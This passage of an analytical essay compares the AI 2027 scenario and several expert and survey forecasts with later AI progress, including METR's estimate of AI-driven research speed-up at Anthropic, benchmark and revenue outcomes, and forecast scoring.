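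Progress slower than the scenario's shouldn't have surprised anyone who knew what the authors believed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that by publication Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion" had moved to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year. If we take the middle of each year, the explosion comes 27 months after publication in the story and 39 months after in his median forecast. That implies progress at about 69% of the scenario's pace, close to what the team measured in February. Readers who took the title as a forecast would have thought the authors' forecasts were less accurate than they were.

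Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note to the February grades that raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% as of July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may come from the change of questions, because they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which AI had missed by more than ten points. They also found a clear miss. In the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese state merges the country's AI projects, but nothing like that had happened.

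### The November surprise

In the autumn of 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speed-up.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a wide range of estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still concluded that Anthropic had crossed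 its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted it into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The earlier readings compared how far AI had come since April 2025, on measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, while the November reading compared how much AI was adding to the speed of progress at one company. They therefore don't show that progress had gone from 75% of the scenario's pace to more than 100%. Progress can be behind schedule overall and still be moving faster than planned. But the August assessment put a closely related measure, the help that AI gives to software research, well behind the scenario and behind most of the other measures.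 Either that help had grown very quickly or at least one of the two estimates was poor.

The team's numerical model had made this result look less likely than their scenario had. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, the model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had introduced this model to replace the one behind the scenario. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. On this measure, the revision seems to have made their forecast less accurate.

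Bayes' rule shows how far one surprising estimate should move a reader. Suppose she starts from the model's 4% and thinks METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her probability rises to 25%. The authors moved much further. All of them now think that in 2027 AI will probably reach a further milestone, when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

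They had other reasons for the change. They got a date of mid-2028 for the milestone by extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them, and late 2027 by extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated. These figures also come from Anthropic, though, and the authors warn that the staff's reports may be too optimistic.

### Panels that gave numbers

Several groups made numerical forecasts for the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its own followers, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed their answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost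 everyone underestimated it*, compared several sets of forecasts in October, including his own as a member of LEAP.

The table shows some of these beside the scenario's claims. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and Cybench is a set of hacking tasks. The revenues are annual rates.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (median) | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
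| AI Digest survey (median) | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey (median) | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey (median) | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, late 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Todd, for LEAP | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
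| Superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July |

Todd's figures agree with the sources where they overlap. His 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's 40.7%, and he quotes the August range of 70 to 90% correctly. But the claim in his title is too broad. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

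They did less well with probabilities. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models, and the median forecaster gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that its ratings would rise for hacking, for biological and similar weapons, and for autonomy. All three rose. The average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three related questions prove very little, but good forecasts of test scores clearly didn't guarantee good forecasts of what the scores would mean for safety.

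The largest errors were in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though Todd noted in October that nobody had formally validated the result.

The LEAP experts had done better. In August and September 2025, 277 of them answered questions on AI in science (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025, *Wave 2*). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Helping with a proof is easier than solving the whole problem, so the two panels answered slightly different questions.

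The deadline also makes the LEAP forecast look better than it was. If the September solution holds up, a 60% chance by 2040 scores 0.16, which is good. But if the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast implied about 6% a year, or roughly 8% by the end of 2026, which would have scored about 0.85. Todd gave 7% for a solution by the end of 2027. A reader who learned only that the panel thought such a proof was likely within fifteen years would have been right, but still very surprised by how early it came.

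In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to study threats to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts did, but the 2022 questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics.

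### Did the story beat the numbers?

The scenario forecast revenue better than the AI Digest survey did. This doesn't show that stories forecast better than numbers, because the scenario's successes on revenue and its failures on SWE-bench Verified were both numerical forecasts set inside a story. The scenario also had the advantage of appearing later, in April 2025, whereas the survey's figures dated from 2024, and from as early as August of that year for OpenAI's revenue.

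The forecasters' expectations probably mattered more than their methods. Half of the AI Digest forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. Both groups gave numerical forecasts, but the more bullish group was far more accurate. When progress is rapid, bullish forecasters will do well whether they write scenarios or answer surveys. If progress had stalled in 2025, the cautious panel would have looked better than the scenario.

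Even within one group, the forecast that looks most accurate can change in months. The scenario's underlying model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own forecast was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to reach the harder milestone of replacing human researchers in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

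The authors also did most of the grading, which is a problem because they want governments and companies to slow AI development and so have a reason to find that their warning is coming true. In February, though, their grades were harsher than some outsiders'. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), for example, put reality only about a month behind the scenario and counted essentially every prediction for August 2025 as fulfilled by the end of September. At the end of the year, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still below the predicted 85%.

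FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is a better outside judge because its forecasters had helped with the original timelines and had been the most sceptical. In their *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they called many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality and moved their own date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. They also admitted that a story is hard to evaluate, because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they were.

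Some of the matches FutureSearch found are loose. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired inside the leading company. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The political reasoning may be similar, but in the scenario the government and the leading company work closely together, while in reality the government and Anthropic had fallen out. A reader looking for parallels could probably have found one if the opposite had happened too.

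AI 2027's forecast about hacking is its best match with later events, and a much closer one. It predicted that the training that taught AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AI 2027 had therefore predicted the cause as well as the outcome.

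Other critics dismissed the whole scenario as science fiction. Collier, who had felt this about parts of it, asked Kokotajlo what a story could offer that a bounded numerical forecast couldn't. He called stories a complement to ordinary forecasts, because writing one can show that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that its plot has holes that can't be fixed. Writing a story can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo first asked how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings because he had reached that point in the 2021 story.

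In 2021 he had also written that anyone who later used his mistakes against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own, from the same year, that had turned out better. This is a fair demand for a baseline, but so few people write such stories that winning the comparison wouldn't prove much.

### Direction, order and dates

Readers of both stories learned most from the direction of progress they described. The 2021 essay predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, when few people were discussing any of these. The 2025 scenario drew attention to how much AI was speeding up AI research. Its authors changed their minds in November because of that quantity, so the scenario had identified a good item for a question cluster.

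The order of events was less reliable. AI did become useful for coding before it could do much other research, as the scenario describes. But in the scenario OpenBrain first withholds a powerful model from the public in January 2027, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations nine months before that. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen. In the 2021 essay, AI reaches expert level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and companies build assistants from that technology. Meta's Cicero played the game well in 2022, but assistants came from training on mathematics, coding and web research.

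The scenario's dates were its least useful part, and its authors treated them that way. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding had drifted to late 2029 by the start of 2026, then moved earlier, to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An official who read the scenario in April 2025 could have started hiring people to monitor AI companies' research based only on the direction of progress it described. But she could not have learned from either the story or the panels whether those people had to be ready by 2027 or 2029.
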